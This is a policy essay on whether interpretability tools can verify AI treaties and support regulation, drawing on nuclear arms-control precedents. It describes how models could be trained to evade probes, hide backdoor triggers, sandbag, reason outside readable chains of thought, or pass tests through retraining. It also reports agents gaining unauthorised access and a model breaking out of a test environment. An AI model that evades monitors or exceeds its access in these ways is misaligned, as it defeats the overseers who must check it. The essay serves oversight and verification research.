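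A state could also hide other models from inspectors, and a secret model is easier to run than to train. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, but Llama 3.1 405B can run on 11 H100s, and its weights fit on a pocket-sized disk. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside data centres that inspectors can watch, but a state that wants AI in its weapons is unlikely to agree to that.

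Past treaties have often depended on people to reveal what inspectors could not find. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, until defectors exposed it. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and international inspectors followed. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for AI too. Examining one model's activations would not show that a second, secret model exists, but an engineer who has worked on the second model can report it.

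Either state could tamper with the interpretability tool. The inspected state could rig its computer to show a good score, and the verifier could hide code in the tool that copies secrets. One remedy is for each state to bring its own computer to a sealed room, run the agreed program on both, and release the result only if the two outputs match. The verifier can keep its test prompts secret even if both sides have inspected everything else. It could also include a few models with planted flaws, which would expose a tool rigged to pass everything. The inspected state must not be able to tell which models these are, or it could let the tool work properly just for them.

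A state that knows a probe's coefficients can train its model against them by penalising the model whenever the score w · x + b is positive. The model then learns to plan attacks in a form the probe doesn't detect. If the state commits to the model's weights before the verifier trains a new probe on them, the state can't tailor the model to that probe. It could still train against hundreds of similar probes and hope that the model evades the next one. The auditing games provide little evidence of how well this would work, and the rules of the sandbagging game forbade it.

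*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to add a secret trigger to any classifier, so that anyone with the key can change its answer by slightly altering the input. Given standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find the trigger. For one simple kind of network, the paper proves that even someone with all the weights and training data could not find it. Nobody has proved the same for large language models, but a state has the money and the motive to try to build such a backdoor into one. Interpretability still has the most to offer against this kind of threat. A model that attacks only on a secret signal, like Santos-Grueiro's model B, can pass every test, but its weights must contain the computation that recognises the signal.

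A model that defends a power grid needs to represent attacks on it, so a feature for such attacks could be evidence of a violation or of a good defence. The two states would have to agree beforehand on which readings count as violations and on settings such as the metric and the layers to examine. Mahale's experiment showed that such choices can easily change the result, even when nobody has a reason to prefer a different one.

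A weakness in any of the five conditions limits how much strengthening the others can help. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If the chance that nobody prepared the model rises from 90% to 99%, the total rises to 65%. If there is instead a 50% chance that the rival has another model, the total starts at 33%, and a perfect method for detecting preparation would raise it only to 36%.

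### Three inspections or seven

States have made arms agreements without being certain of compliance, but some negotiations have failed because the parties could not agree how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

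Suppose instruments record 70 suspicious tremors a year, of which 5 are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 42% chance. Better evidence about where to look would raise both chances, but not to certainty. Whether 20% is enough depends on how much a government fears a secret test and how much it fears spies among the inspectors. Daley stresses that the numbers of inspections, three and seven, were political judgements and did not come from seismologists. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

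Uncertainty also helped opponents of a nuclear test ban argue against it. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

Opponents of an AI treaty would find interpretability easier to criticize than seismology. Lists of a model's features are incomplete, so opponents could ask what the missing features do, and nobody could answer. Supporters could reply that the verifier only needs to make cheating risky enough to deter it, as in the inspection game, but that argument requires error rates that both governments believe. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for producing such figures. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring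 nuclear tests, and negotiators later used some of them in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI models would change many times in two decades, so Daley thinks an equivalent group would need much shorter cycles.

### What past treaties let inspectors see

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*.

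The INF Treaty is a better precedent for tracking AI hardware than for interpreting models. Its inspectors checked whether a banned missile was leaving the factory, and they did not need to understand its guidance system or find out what its owners intended to do with it. The closest equivalent for AI would be inspectors at the door of a data centre, counting chips and monitoring how much data leaves.

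Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other directly, without an international body, in 95% of cases. If an agreement between the United States and China followed that pattern, each government would have to find its own interpretability experts to serve as inspectors. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than chemical inspectors, because they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a banned substance is present.

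A state can also stop allowing inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted on-site inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, and old inspections were still of some use in estimating warhead numbers because a large arsenal takes years to build. An old inspection of an AI model would be much less useful, because the model's owner can retrain it within days.

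Governments also refuse access for commercial reasons. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why biology is so hard to inspect. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. Harmless and dangerous uses are even more closely mixed in a frontier model, because the same weights can be used to write advertisements and plan cyberattacks.

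Better interpretability tools could make this problem worse. A tool that can find a hidden objective might also find what the model knows about a state's submarines, or show how its developer trained it. Daley makes a similar point about chip monitoring, that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools as well as present ones. Activations that look harmless today could reveal much more in five years, so a cautious state would release fewer of them. The verifier would then be less certain and have reason to ask for more.

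### A yes-or-no answer about a secret object

Nuclear scientists have worked on this conflict for decades. When a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the container holds a real warhead, but the state can't let them see the design. The usual solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation, electronics compare the result with agreed values, and inspectors see only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such systems between 1996 and 2002. Their weak point is the electronics, because the host state worries that they store the measurement and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch can turn the light green.

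In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a protocol for verifying nuclear warheads in which no instrument records the secret design. Inspectors compare the object being checked with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from missiles already in service. The detectors can be tubes of liquid in which neutrons create bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with.

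1. The host knows that when neutrons pass through the genuine warhead, detector i will count Tᵢ of them. It secretly preloads two identical sets of detectors, giving each detector N − Tᵢ counts.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use for the genuine warhead and which for the object in the container.
3. Neutrons pass through both. If the object produces cᵢ new counts, the total at detector i is N − Tᵢ + cᵢ.
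4. The inspector reads the totals. If the object is the same as the genuine warhead, cᵢ = Tᵢ and every detector shows N, apart from random noise. A row of equal numbers reveals nothing about the design.

A host with a dummy could preload one set of detectors to match the dummy. But half of the time, the inspector would use that set for the genuine warhead, and the numbers would be wrong. The host has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of passing five rounds undetected.

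Comparing AI models is easier than comparing warheads, because a digital fingerprint can show that two sets of weights are identical without revealing either. Finding a suitable reference model is harder. A reference warhead only has to be a real warhead, but a reference model would have to be free of hidden objectives, and nobody knows how to establish that. If it had a hidden objective, every exact copy would have it too and would still pass the comparison. A different model would fail even if it were harmless, because separately trained models have different weights.

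Nuclear inspectors also have a physical signature to measure. Plutonium emits the same radiation whoever owns it, and the owner cannot change that, whereas a model might be trained to mislead a probe. A hidden objective has no known physical or mathematical signature. A state could still put a probe behind an information barrier that showed inspectors only a green or red light. This would protect the model's secrets, but the result would be no more accurate than the probe.

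The barrier could make mistakes harder to correct. In the sandbagging game, a larger comparison sample cleared up a false alarm about the harmless model Maple. An inspector who saw only a red light could not have discovered the mistake. The accused state could reveal more data to clear its name, but it would have agreed to the barrier to keep that data secret.

### Are limits on computing enough?

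Supporters of compute limits can argue that states don't need interpretability to check each other's AI. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, nobody has to find out what such a model would do. Daley defends training compute as a target for the near future because a large run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and produces evidence before the model is complete, so inspectors could raise the alarm in time to stop it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge using compute as a substitute. In their view, an ideal treaty might require international approval of a safety case for dangerous AI, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out how states would verify it.

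The main objection is that a limit on computing gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. If a dangerous capability now takes C operations to train, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then the limit stops preventing that capability after

t = ln(C/L) / ln r

years. With C = 10²⁶ and L = 10²⁵, this takes about two years if efficiency triples annually, and one year if it improves tenfold. States could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller data centres and more ordinary businesses. Harack and colleagues assume rapid progress of this kind, and Scher and Thiergart call it a core difficulty. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. He considers compute a useful warning sign but not a permanent measure of capability.

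States could extend monitoring to the computing that models use when they answer, but the number of operations doesn't show what the computing is for. An agent might use the same amount of computing to design a vaccine or to plan an attack on a power grid. If states want to allow powerful models but forbid certain uses, they will eventually have to check the models or their output.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that interpretability is the best way to check. To find out whether a small model has a dangerous capability, a verifier would probably do better to fine-tune and test it, as the auditors did with Cedar in the sandbagging game. The case for interpretability is stronger where a treaty depends on how a model would respond to a signal that the verifier doesn't know. Even then, the treaty would be worth little unless the verifier also tracked chips, because its rival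 could otherwise run a second model somewhere else. An agreement about chips could be useful without interpretability.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In early September 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that they planned their first official talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), does not mention inspections or data exchange in its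 passage on the dialogue and the channel.

Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's one-page statement gave few details. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Interpretability could conceivably help if, for example, one state's agents attacked the other's computers without orders. The first state might want to prove that the attack was an accident, and could offer evidence from the model's activations along with its logs. The other state would have good reason to suspect that the evidence was made up, and would want to run the model itself.

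When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions other safeguards but describes no way of checking compliance. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

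Harack and colleagues consider agreements regulating AI-enabled weapons, such as this one, the hardest to verify. Interpretability would not help much, because whether a person approves a strike depends on military procedure and on the ordinary software that connects a model to a weapon. An officer who approved every target within seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording, and a verifier could not detect this by examining the model. A verifier could examine whether an agent would try to act without approval, but would still have to establish that the armed forces used that agent and no other.

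The United States has meanwhile moved towards denying chips to China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. Daley notes that a state expecting a decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring.

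Export controls could make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will need Beijing's permission to count chips in factories as well as in data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have to settle tariffs and their trade truce.

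## What should governments do while the tools are immature?

Governments have to make rules for frontier models without knowing whether interpretability will ever be good enough to check them. If reliable tools are two years away, it makes sense to prepare for them now. If they are ten years away, governments will need other ways to check models for most of that time, and if they never come, any rule that depends on them will fail. LawAI (2026), the institute that published the proposal for treaty-following agents, calls research and policy that preserve flexibility while nobody knows how AI will develop "radical optionality". By that standard, a policy is worth adopting early if it helps whether the tools mature soon, late or never.

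### How soon might the tools mature?

When Amodei called for an "MRI for AI" in 2025, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on understanding their models. If such AI arrived in 2027 and reliable diagnosis in 2030, even a two-year lead would end a year before the diagnosis was available.

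This is one person's forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* reports that "AI companies" project 5 to 10 years, but its only source is Amodei's essay.

In December 2026, the 2027 goal looks hard to meet. On the AuditBench models that concealed their faults best, white-box tools made an investigator slightly worse at finding those faults. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to explain why models misbehave and to catch them as they do it, so the shift doesn't mean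 the longer project has failed.

Anthropic has met other safety goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty programme combined by January 2027, and Anthropic finished in October. The company could measure success by comparing the two sets of jailbreaks, but knowing whether a tool detects "most" of a model's problems would require a list of all of them.

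AI could bring the date forward by doing more of the research. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks, and finding an unknown fault isn't one. Even if interpretability research also doubled its speed, the models it has to explain would be advancing just as fast. Some people think trouble could come long before 2030. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

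### Six policies and three futures

In this table, "soon" means by about 2028, "late" means in the 2030s, and "never" means the tools stay roughly as useful as they are today.

| Policy | Tools mature soon | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research and shared test models | Governments have people who can use the tools | Progress comes sooner | Tests expose tools that don't work |
| Make developers disclose what they find in internals | Good methods spread faster | A public record builds up | Readers learn how little the readings show |
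| Add internal evidence to voluntary testing | Evaluators already have practice | Some useful leads | A modest waste of staff time |
| State in law what behavioural tests can prove | Room for better evidence | Less false assurance in the meantime | Less false assurance permanently |
| Make developers keep models open to scrutiny | A cost that may become unnecessary | Keeps another way of checking motives | Keeps perhaps the best way there is |
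| Mandate interpretability audits now | Useful, if the rule can change quickly | Years of weak certificates | Permanent box-ticking |

A mandate is the only one of the six that could easily do more harm than good.

### Paying for research and for tests of the tools

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the US government make interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies such as the National Science Foundation to budget for it, and they would request the money from Congress. Besides grants, the memo suggests prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. It also proposes that agencies attack AI systems meant for high-stakes uses and have interpretability researchers help repair the weaknesses they find.

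The field is small enough for modest sums to matter. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability. Doubling that number would cost between $10.5 million and $21 million a year at $350,000 each, roughly the whole 2026 budget of the US testing institute. Finding the extra researchers would be harder than paying them. In comments to the US government, Anthropic (2023) recommended grants for universities and nonprofits, where researchers can do useful work on smaller models without joining a frontier company.

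Governments could do even more good by testing the tools. A public body could keep a collection of models, some harmless and some with planted faults, and let researchers examine them without saying which were which, so that developers could not tune their tools to the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute has already run one such exercise, the sandbagging game. The collection would need hundreds of models to give reliable estimates of the tools' error rates, and no single company has much reason to build it for its competitors.

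Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but there have been plenty of natural ones in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. If developers kept the exact versions of the models involved, researchers could test whether tools that work on planted faults also work on natural ones.

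At present, developers may not have to keep the evidence needed to investigate a safety incident. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must preserve. A law could require them to keep the weights, prompts, instructions and logs. They would not need to store the activations, which investigators could recompute. Investigators could use the tools of 2032 to re-examine an incident from 2026. The logs would be useful even if the tools never improved.

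The memo's last proposal, which is weaker, is for federal agencies to prefer more interpretable AI systems, for example by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult. Until they have one, vendors could win contracts with impressive lists of features found in their models, even though standard tests can barely distinguish learned features from random ones.

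### Disclosure and testing

Amodei opposed mandatory interpretability audits in 2025 because it was "not even clear" what a law should require companies to do. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He hoped they would learn from one another and compete to look responsible.

A badly written disclosure rule would reward developers for not examining their models' activations, because those that look closely will find signs of evaluation awareness and recklessness, as Anthropic did, and have to report them. The rule should therefore require every developer to disclose whether it examined activations, which methods it used, how often those methods fail on known faults, and what it found. A developer would be allowed to skip the examination but would have to disclose that publicly.

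By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers should have to assess powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also argued that governments should be able to block models that fail. The company he heads has invested heavily in interpretability, but he isn't asking governments to require it by name. His list doesn't mention it, and neither do the headings of the five principles for legislation he proposed in November, which include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Testers could still use interpretability, particularly to assess loss of control.

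Adding interpretability to voluntary testing is an inexpensive way to gain experience with it, as long as it doesn't delay other tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this danger in its comments on a proposed US framework. Under that proposal, the federal testing institute would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but developers could release the model anyway if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the testing institute's staff and tools. If evaluators spent their limited time training probes, they could run out of time for tests that already work. A separate team could examine the model's internals in parallel and publish its results later, without delaying the release decision.

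Lawmakers could meanwhile state how much a passed behavioural test proves, as Seth and Sankarapu recommend, so that nobody mistakes a pass for proof that a model has no hidden objective. Companies have previously overstated what such tests can do. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that methods such as input-output tests would always be better than source code for verifying an AI system's performance. Google had a point about performance, but its claim doesn't extend to how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

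Neither interpretability nor any other method can prove that a model has no hidden objective, so a law that demanded proof would in effect ban frontier models. A workable law would let a developer leave the question unresolved if its monitoring and other safeguards could contain a model with such an objective.

### A duty to keep models open to scrutiny

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can often read a model's motives there without interpretability tools, as they could with one of Anthropic's overt saboteurs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this reasoning as an imperfect but useful view into otherwise opaque systems.

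It is getting harder to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of "scrutability", roughly how well people can examine what a system is doing and why.

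Competition, however, could discourage developers from keeping models' reasoning readable. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, explains that models might perform just as well at lower cost if they stopped reasoning in human language. Every developer might prefer that all models stay readable, yet fear being the only one to pay for it. The paper calls the extra cost of readability the "monitorability tax". Companies could probably keep to a voluntary agreement if the tax were, say, 1% of running costs. At 50%, a company that broke the agreement could undercut all the others, so preserving readability would take a law, and perhaps a treaty to stop foreign rivals from undercutting companies that complied. Readability would not be worth preserving if the tax exceeded its benefit to society.

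Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that make sense however large the tax turns out to be. Developers would publish tests of monitorability in their system cards, and governments would build ways to verify compliance before they needed them. Researchers would look for other ways to monitor models, in case models stop reasoning in words.

A regulator could start by measuring how much a model depends on written reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hard problems when it can write out its reasoning. If it solves only 30% when it has to answer immediately, it needs the writing for much of its hard thinking. If it solves 75%, it can do nearly all of that thinking where nobody can read it. A law could require developers to report both figures for every model, which would show how this dependence changes over time, even before anyone agreed on a limit.

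This duty would be most valuable if interpretability matures late or never. If it matures soon, readable reasoning might no longer be worth requiring, so the law should have a review date. Publishing the reasoning could also undermine the duty. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from users partly because it feared that publishing it would create pressure to train away the alarming passages, which could teach a model to keep such thoughts out of its writing.

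### What training against the test does

Activations have the same problem. If companies need a clean reading to release a model, they will train models until the reading is clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a probe detects 80 of them without any false alarms. The reliability of a clean reading then depends on what developers do with those 80 models.

| What happens to the 80 flagged models | Bad models among those cleared | Share |
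|---|---|---|
| Developers scrap them | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Retraining removes every fault | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Retraining removes half the faults and hides the rest | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Retraining hides every fault | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

In the last case, the probe does nothing except make everyone feel safer. The third case is harder to judge. Retraining has made the models safer overall, since 40 of them no longer have the fault, but the probe can't detect it in any of the 60 that still do.

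Amodei compared the process to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it worked. The comparison holds if the second scan only measures the result, but not if training rewards a low score on the scan, because training can then change what the scan measures without fixing the underlying problem.

Developers could also game a test without training against it. If each version of a bad model has an independent 20% chance of passing, a company that makes ten versions has an 89% chance that at least one will pass.

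A regulator could reduce both risks by testing models with its own secret probes, replacing them regularly, and requiring companies to report every version they submitted. Developers could still train with different probes. These measures would not help against a training method that hides a fault from all probes of a similar kind, and nobody knows how common such methods would become if large profits depended on them. Companies would have less reason to hide anything if the regulator used probe readings only to decide which models to test further.

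### False confidence and frozen techniques

Interpretability can also look more scientific than it is. An official who would question a table of test scores might accept a diagram of a model's "honesty circuit", even if another metric would have produced a different diagram. To guard against this, certificates could state the method's error rate, such as "this method misses about one in five planted faults", instead of "no deception found". Companies can be that frank when the law requires it. In its filing to go public, which Kornbluh quotes, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

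A mandate could also lock in a technique that researchers are about to replace. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It averages Jacobians, tables of how a small change in each activation would affect later ones, over many positions in a text, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either the original or another improvement that had appeared in between, so a law that named the original lens would have been out of date within a year.

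Supporters of a mandate can reply that the law should require a result instead, such as a minimum detection rate on test models that the regulator keeps secret. They can also argue that if lawmakers start only when the tools are ready, the rules will arrive late. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI has changed completely.

A standby power would address both sides' concerns better than a mandate. Lawmakers would authorise a regulator now to require evidence from a model's internals, but only for uses in which an interpretability method has passed public trials. The European Commission can already demand a model's weights, so the EU mainly lacks the trials. If no method ever passes, the power does no harm, provided that nobody treats its existence as a safeguard.

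### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Critics can point to easier problems that governments haven't solved. Kornbluh describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office in which staff posing as attackers got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators found this weakness by asking the chatbots questions, and better safeguards could reduce it without anyone examining the models' internals. Model weights that aren't secured against theft are also dangerous, even if their owner understands the model well.

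For the next year or two, the critics are probably right that governments should put more evaluators, better security and proper incident records first. These would help in all three futures, and interpretability depends on them, because an auditor needs access to a secure copy of the right model and an incident investigator needs the logs. But governments could afford to fund interpretability as well. Doubling the number of pragmatic interpretability researchers would cost at most about a quarter of what IFP thinks the US institute needs each year, so cutting interpretability would not save enough to pay for the rest.

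The two also work together. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The logs show that an agent attacked a company, but they may not show whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

### A ladder of uses

It is more useful to ask what a government could safely do with a particular interpretability result than whether interpretability "works". The result needs to be more reliable when a mistake would cause more harm.

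| Use | What it demands | Have current methods reached it? | By whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research aid | Results that suggest ideas and that others can repeat | Yes | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Lead for further testing | More real faults found in the same time, at a tolerable cost in false leads | For some faults, but not reliably when models conceal them | AuditBench, Lindsey |
| Supporting evidence | Known error rates on similar faults, thresholds fixed in advance, a repeat by outsiders, other evidence that fails for different reasons | Partly, for narrow probes | Developers' own reports, mostly |
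| Sole basis of a decision | All of that, plus proof that it works on natural faults and on models trained to evade it | No | Nobody claims it |

Anthropic's experiment in suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence that interpretability methods can supply leads. The researchers used interpretability to work out how to run a better test, then took their evidence from the model's behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this work first among the cases that influenced him.

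Interpretability could serve as supporting evidence in Anthropic's published argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere. This claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, a review of how the company trained its current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Readings of activations would most naturally be part of the alignment assessment, so if they were wrong, the claim would lose only some of its support. Such readings could also help measure how common evaluation awareness is, and the report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than Anthropic believes.

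The weight governments give an interpretability result should depend on what the tool found as well as on the method. Even an unreliable tool can provide a useful lead if it suggests a fault that an auditor can check. When a tool finds no fault, that should count as supporting evidence only if the method has already found most faults of a similar kind in a blind trial. A probe that has passed such a trial for weapons requests would need a separate one for hidden objectives.

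Somebody would have to keep the ladder up to date. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions a proposal for a working group on interpretability and control standards at NIST, the US standards agency, which could do this if it had access to secret test models. The group would need to move methods down the ladder as well as up. A probe that catches 80% of planted faults this year might catch far fewer once developers have trained a generation of models against similar probes, so it should lose its place unless it passes a new trial on new models.
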